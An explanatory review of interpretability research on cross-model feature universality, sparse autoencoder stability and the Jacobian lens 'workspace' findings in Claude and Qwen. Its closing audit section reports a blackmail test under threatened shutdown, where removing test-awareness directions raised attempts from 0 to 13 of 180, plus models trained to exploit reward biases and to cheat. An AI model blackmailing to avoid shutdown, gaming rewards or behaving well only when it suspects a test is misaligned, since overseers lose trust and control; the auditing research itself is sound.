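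In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an average correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. The researchers acknowledge that this cutoff is arbitrary. Models with a low share may still have learned the same things, because one model can spread across many neurons what another represents in one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the neurons that recur across models appear early in training, that over 80% of them persist from one checkpoint to the next, and that removing them significantly raises the loss.

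Sparse autoencoders vary between training runs, even on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Some of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions.

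Newer studies of smaller dictionaries found more agreement between training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average match of 93.3% between runs for dictionaries with only 15 latents.

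Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents occupy nearly the same subspace in every run, though each run divides it up differently, so these latents aren't pure noise. A researcher who can't find a latent again should therefore check whether the new dictionary's latents span its direction. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but descriptions of the latents could still score well. So retraining an autoencoder to see which latents recur is a better test for learned structure than the explanation scores that Heap and colleagues criticised.

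These rates affect how much a latent's absence means. If a learned latent reappears in only 40% of retrainings, a single retraining will fail to produce it 60% of the time even when nothing about the model has changed, and three independent retrainings will all fail 22% of the time. The rate is probably lower for another developer's model, which differs in more than its seed.

### The four possible outcomes

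Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a new model and looks for it in an earlier model from the same developer and in an open model of equal size.

| Earlier model | Open model | Explanations that fit | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Shared design, similar learning from similar text, or a pipeline error | Random weights, then new text and rewritten code |
| Present | Absent | The developer's tokenizer, data or optimizer, or inherited weights | An open model that shares one of these |
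| Absent | Present | A change that brought the new model closer to the open one, such as a new optimizer or more training | Checkpoints from before and after the change |
| Absent | Absent | A new learned feature, an unusual design choice, chance or an accident of one run | New text, then another seed |

A pattern that appears in every model tested could be either real or an artifact. Massive activations, an artifact, appear in all seven of the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, and the number circles, a learned pattern, appear in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. Replications of the J-lens results on Qwen models are ambiguous for the same reason. Most open models share a basic design and a good deal of web training text, so testing more of them doesn't help much to tell the two apart. A model with a different design but similar training text is more informative, as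 is one with the same design and very different text.

A pattern's absence from the open model is just as easy to misread. If the model's tokenizer splits 360 into three tokens, no single position holds the whole number from the start, so a search for a number helix at one position could fail. A model trained on little computer code may not have learned a feature for it. Training with the Muon optimizer can also prevent outlier channels that Adam would have produced.

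The researcher may also have looked at the wrong layer. The spike appears in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B, so a comparison at layer 5 would find it in only one of them. Usama and Chang used a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Layers before the point where the probe could do this had a CKA similarity of 0.875 between models, while later layers had only 0.274. A pattern in a late layer is therefore less likely to have a close match in another model.

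### What to match besides the number of parameters

Two models with the same number of parameters can have different shapes. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, so layer 20 is 56% of the way through the first and 71% through the second. Comparing layers at the same relative depth is a sensible default, though the spike example shows that it can miss a pattern.

| Property | What a mismatch can change |
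|---|---|
| Width | Chance levels for CKA and cosines, and the highest possible kurtosis |
| Depth | The number of layer pairs to search and the stage each layer has reached |
| Normalisation | The size of massive activations and outlier channels |
| Attention type | Attention sinks and spikes, which gated attention greatly reduces |
| Position encoding | Position patterns such as GPT-2's helix |
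| Tokenizer | Where words and numbers end, and which positions correspond |
| Post-training | Features that fire on chat template tokens |

The optimizer and the training data belong on the list too, but developers often don't publish them. If the tokenizers differ, the researcher can compare activations at the last token of each word instead of at the same token position. It is best to compare base models with base models. A chat model can run on plain text without its template, but post-training will still have changed its weights.

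The inputs must also be the same, and the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared random sets of five vowels, the gap between two representations differed by 0.146 on average from one set to another, more than twice the 0.055 gap they wanted to measure.

No two independently developed models match on everything, but several imperfect matches can still be useful if they differ in different ways. Suppose a pattern appears in three open models with the same normalisation but different tokenizers, and is missing from a fourth that shares a tokenizer with one of them but normalises differently. Normalisation is then the first thing to test, ideally by training two small models that differ only in normalisation.

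## A proposed workspace in the middle layers

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the middle layers of the company's Claude models hold a small, changing set of representations, each linked to a word, which the models use in reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call this set a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. They found it with a new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), and most of their measurements depend on it. An auditor therefore has to ask whether each reported property belongs to the model or comes from the lens.

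The simplest example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's output for the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

### From derivatives to words

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The final layer's vector at the same or a later position t′ then changes by approximately Kδ. K is the Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in final channel i per unit of change in channel j at layer ℓ. There is a different K for every text and every pair of positions, and the J-lens uses their average:

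J = average of K over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. In a text that asks about legs, a push towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely. Effects specific to one text should mostly cancel over many texts, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

To turn an activation h into words, the lens replaces all later layers with J and then applies the model's own final steps:

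lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. If we ignore the normalisation, a token whose row in W_U is u gets the score

u · (J h) = (Jᵀu) · h

The vector Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector. It is a direction at layer ℓ, so researchers can use it to look for the token in an activation or to steer the model towards it.

The older logit lens leaves out J and applies the unembedding directly to h. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the model's final output, so it often shows the answer at layers where the J-lens shows an intermediate step. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of the steps than either other lens. Averaging J over ten prompts was enough to beat both.

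### Why J-space is not a subspace

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has channels, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire stream. Every activation is then some combination of them, and lying in their span doesn't distinguish one activation from any other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that can be built from at most k J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less.

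Suppose the stream has two channels and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose J-lens vectors point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With k = 1, J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The vectors at 0 and 120 degrees are both in J-space, but their sum, which points at 60 degrees, is not. A subspace would contain that sum and the opposite of each vector, but J-space contains neither. With a larger k, J-space is the union of k-dimensional cones, one for each possible choice of k tokens.

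J-space is very flexible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 of them, and some choice will fit part of almost any activation. A greedy search finds a good choice, but others might fit nearly as well. The researchers therefore had to show that J-lens vectors do better than other large sets of directions.

### Controls on the vectors and the heads

The first control was a set of random directions of the same size. The researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next vector improved the reconstruction less than another random direction would. This happened at a median of about 25 vectors in the middle layers and at close to zero in the first third of the network. At these counts, J-space explained at most 10% more of the variance than the random directions did.

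This shows that not every large dictionary would fit equally well. But the paper doesn't say whether the random directions matched the activations' covariance. A matched baseline might remove much of the difference in fit, as with GPT-2's sensitive directions.

The 25 vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", the lens shows "whale", "fish" and "ocean" too. For lists of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 included about six of the words read so far when the researchers combined all the middle layers, but only one or two at a single layer.

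A second control shuffled token positions. In the middle layers, the lens's top word often stays the same from one token to the next, and it does so more often than after shuffling. This difference can't come from a few words ranking first everywhere, because those words would match just as often after shuffling. However, shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens, so the test can't show that the model is actively holding a word in place.

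The third control applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors. This preserves their lengths and the angles between them but removes their alignment with the model's weights. The researchers looked for attention heads that pass a set of directions from one token to another strongly and without mixing them up. The best heads for the real vectors did much better on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones, so the vectors' lengths and angles alone don't explain the result.

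The rotation control leaves another explanation open. J comes from derivatives through the model's later blocks, so its vectors should line up with whatever those blocks pass on. This could also explain why feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to ten times as much as random directions. A closer control would keep J but replace each token's unembedding vector u with a random vector r of similar covariance. If the resulting directions Jᵀr spread just as well, the link to words would not explain why J-lens vectors spread well.

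The researchers then switched off the best 1% of heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads from the same layers. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained without the best heads, against 86% without the random ones. The researchers also tested whether Claude could name a concept they had injected into its activations. Switching off the best heads reduced its success rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

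The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen heads, which rules out general damage to attention at that depth as the explanation. But they weren't matched for strength, and the researchers had picked the chosen heads partly for their strong output. Switching off the chosen heads changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so some of the difference may come from a larger disturbance.

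### Splitting a concept in two

Even if J-lens vectors can steer Claude, other directions for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance.

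They used these parts in a swap. Let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts of two directions v₁ and v₂ in an activation. Exchanging the amounts gives

h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

and leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. In one test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. A second test used 90 two-step questions, with concept vectors averaged from prompts that implied the same intermediate step in different ways. There, the new answer had to come first.

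| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming test is the less surprising of the two, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model says. The researchers also rescaled all the swaps in that test to the same size. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so they enlarged it about fourfold. The result shows that J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but not how much they contribute at their natural size.

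The two-step test is stronger evidence because the model never says the intermediate word. The last row also helps explain the 28% in the row above it. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering J-space, so the remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space.

Another experiment is harder to explain as general damage. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that depended on naming the language or reasoning about it, and hardly affected continuation. Claude must therefore also represent the language somewhere that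 the swap doesn't reach.

The character counts from the line-break study behave the same way. When Claude only has to break lines at the right width, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't change the line breaks. If Claude is asked for the count, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes its answer. A learned, useful signal can therefore lie entirely outside J-space.

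The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance fell sharply on two-step questions but hardly changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. This may be because harder tasks are easier to disrupt, but mathematics problems provide a partial check. With the vectors removed, Claude did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer the same problems directly. We would expect this if the written steps can replace the ones normally held in J-space.

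Together, the swaps are good evidence that Claude uses many of these directions in reasoning, but they don't always work. In a test that applied several different questions to the same item, swapping one country for another changed the top answer correctly in 42 of 48 cases, while swapping numbers never did. Claude may do small-number arithmetic elsewhere, or its representation of a number may not match the J-lens vector for the number's token.

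### Does the lens create the layer boundaries?

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. The J-lens's output is mostly noise before this range and mainly shows the next token after it. The CKA between different layers' J-lens vectors also shows an early, a middle and a late block.

All of these measurements use the lens, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundaries might be artifacts of it. J replaces all later layers with one average linear map, which is probably a worse approximation when it replaces more layers. An early layer could therefore hold word-like content that the lens can't recover. The researchers also measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

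They tested the lower boundary with an experiment that doesn't need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for country B towards its value for country A:

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

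The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 as α increased and then jumped to near 1, as if the model represented one country at a time. For the most ambiguous mixtures, individual sentences were also near one country or the other.

This shows that something changes near the proposed boundary independently of the lens. But the change is gradual and starts well before the workspace does. The range of α over which the switch happens narrows steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth. Janiak and colleagues had already found similar jumps between stable regions in other models, and a network could have them without having a workspace. The experiment also used only country names, and no real text produces a mixture of two embeddings as an input.

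Models with random weights would be a useful control for the boundaries. A random network also has a Jacobian and an unembedding, so a researcher can compute J-lens vectors for it and look for the same blocks, number of active vectors and amplification. Gurnee and colleagues didn't include this control. Their comparison with a pretrained base model shows that the structure doesn't require chat training, but they don't know when it forms during pretraining. Random weights couldn't control for the two-step swaps, because an untrained model can't answer the questions.

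In Elie's open-model study, the arrangement of J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens in Qwen3 1.7B also forms three blocks of layers. Two independent fits of the lens to the same model have a CKA of about 0.997, so sampling noise in the prompts doesn't cause the blocks. A different kind of text could still change them.

The J-lens vectors of different trained models have a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths. In the middle layers, these sets of vectors have 200 to 600 effective dimensions, so the formula for chance CKA gives about 0.05 to 0.15 for randomly paired tokens. The models therefore share some structure. Part of it may come from the unembeddings, since every J-lens vector is a linear function of an unembedding vector, and related words probably have similar unembedding vectors in both models.

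### What the average favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, published in October, asked which directions survive the averaging. An average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. For a direction v of length one, they write the strength of its averaged effect as

‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The magnitude a is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of this size that remains after averaging the effect over distances between tokens. The context coherence ρ_c is the share of that result that remains after also averaging over texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

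If a direction has an effect of size 1 that always points the same way, all three factors are 1. If the effect reverses in half the texts, ρ_c is zero and the direction vanishes from the average, even if it is important in each text. An effect that reverses from one token to the next disappears in the same way. The lens therefore favours directions with large effects that are consistent across tokens and many contexts.

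This weakens some of the structural evidence. The average partly selects for words that stay at the top of the lens from token to token. The theory also explains why J-space can hold so little variance. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a large effect on the output, while another has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect. The lens would select the first, which holds about 0.01% of the variance. If the standard deviations were swapped, it would select a channel with nearly all the variance. The 10% figure therefore isn't evidence that the model has a workspace of limited capacity.

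Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors on held-out text in four open models. The leading directions of J beat random directions on all of them. Principal components were a harder baseline for magnitude, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens's directions after the first five. The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden variables whose coherence they could control. When they varied how fast the variables cycled, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

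The theory has two relevant gaps. It describes the leading directions of J, whereas J-space consists of sparse combinations of token vectors. It also averages effects only from the next token onward, while the original lens includes the effect on the current token. This omitted effect could be substantial, since Elie found that at most a quarter of a nudge's effect reaches the next token.

The theory that the lens favours steady, widely shared effects doesn't by itself explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the directions form a workspace. They propose a related family of lenses that weight the effect at distance τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, so larger values of ω pick out faster-changing information. Repeating the swaps with these lenses would help show whether slow directions have a special role in reasoning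 or are just the ones the original lens can find.

### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic shared a draft of the paper with Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The review includes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, which he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia.

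They mostly used 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each because their vectors were unusually long, a sensible precaution against massive activations. They also had to write new test questions, so a failure could come from the questions or the model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept "in mind" while copying text | Moderate success |
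| Blocks of layers | Present but less clean, with four or five bands in total |
| Intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Correct word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Concept suggested by association | Low scores, which the team counts as a success |
| Two-step facts | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes in poetry | Failed |
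| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The association result depends on which words count as correct. The test accepted only one word per prompt, but when the team read individual examples, they found that related words ranked much higher. For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda suggests that the team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable. Both are possible, but these two tasks provided some of the clearest examples of intermediate steps in Claude. In the arithmetic example, 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A separate test patched in average activations for other values and found that each number mattered at about the layer where the lens first showed it clearly.

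The two-step facts raise a more basic problem. Take the question of which city is the capital of the country that makes champagne. Nanda considers the possibility that the model never works out "France" as a separate step. It might combine a general direction for Frenchness, f, with a direction for capital cities, p, to get "Paris". "France" would be the same f combined with a direction for countries, n. With g as the corresponding direction for China, swapping the countries moves the activation along

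(g + n) − (f + n) = g − f

and swapping Paris for Beijing moves it along

(g + p) − (f + p) = g − f

Because the two swaps are identical, swapping the countries would change the answer even if the model had never used the country as a step. J-lens vectors are linear functions of the unembedding vectors, so any relation of this kind in the unembedding carries over to every layer.

If this explanation is right, both swaps should work at the same layers, but in Claude the swap of the intermediate concept takes effect earlier than the swap of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda therefore thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer was at least as effective throughout as swapping the intermediate concept, so the replication doesn't show that Qwen uses the intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy and relied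 on pairs like France and Paris.

The rival explanation may also apply to the 42 successful country swaps in Claude, since a shared national direction is most plausible for facts such as capitals and languages. The layer comparison covered the two-step questions but not the country swaps.

Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory persuasive, especially the Claude results on poetry and arithmetic. He regards J-space as an approximation to that memory. A concept may have no single-token name, and even if it has one, averaging over ordinary text will give a noisy direction for it.

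His team also found, unexpectedly, that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen at ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. Steering against the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise the pun or keep to the rhyme. But removing the same directions had little effect, and the researchers had chosen the prompts because these tokens were prominent there. They also used the strongest steering that left the model coherent. The idea that these directions help Qwen handle ambiguous sentences remains a hypothesis until someone tests equally strong steering along other directions active on the same sentences.

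### Reading the lens in an audit

Anthropic also uses the lens to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its answer. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took them for an attack. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation from the transcript alone.

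A blackmail test is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens shows "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, the share of responses stating that Claude was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number attempting blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

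Nanda points out that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which would then change what it does next. In that case, the change in behaviour wouldn't show that a silent belief had been holding the model back. He still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it didn't mention a test.

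The lens also distinguished models with deliberately trained faults from normal ones. For a model trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system, the top words included "reward" and "bias" even on a question such as 17 times 23, while a normal model had neither. But the earlier work on narrow fine-tuning suggests that such training can leave its subject visible even on unrelated inputs. In another model, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent after training on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat, so the lens may have shown what the documents were about rather than an intention to deceive.

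Nanda expects many false positives in ordinary audits. The size of the search is part of the reason. The top 25 words at each of 1,000 token positions in 25 layers give 625,000 entries, and a reader who already suspects deception will probably find a few that fit. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the words, layers and positions in advance and checking them on similar harmless transcripts.

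Rare events make the problem worse, as Anthropic's own score for test awareness shows. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The researchers compared it with a different method, which turns activations into sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing awareness of a test. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853.

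If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about 26% of the others. That gives 158 flagged positions and roughly 24,000 others. Some of those 24,000 could be cases that the other method missed, but an auditor would have to check about 155 positions for each one that both methods agree on. Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest explanations at the start of an investigation and other methods to test them.
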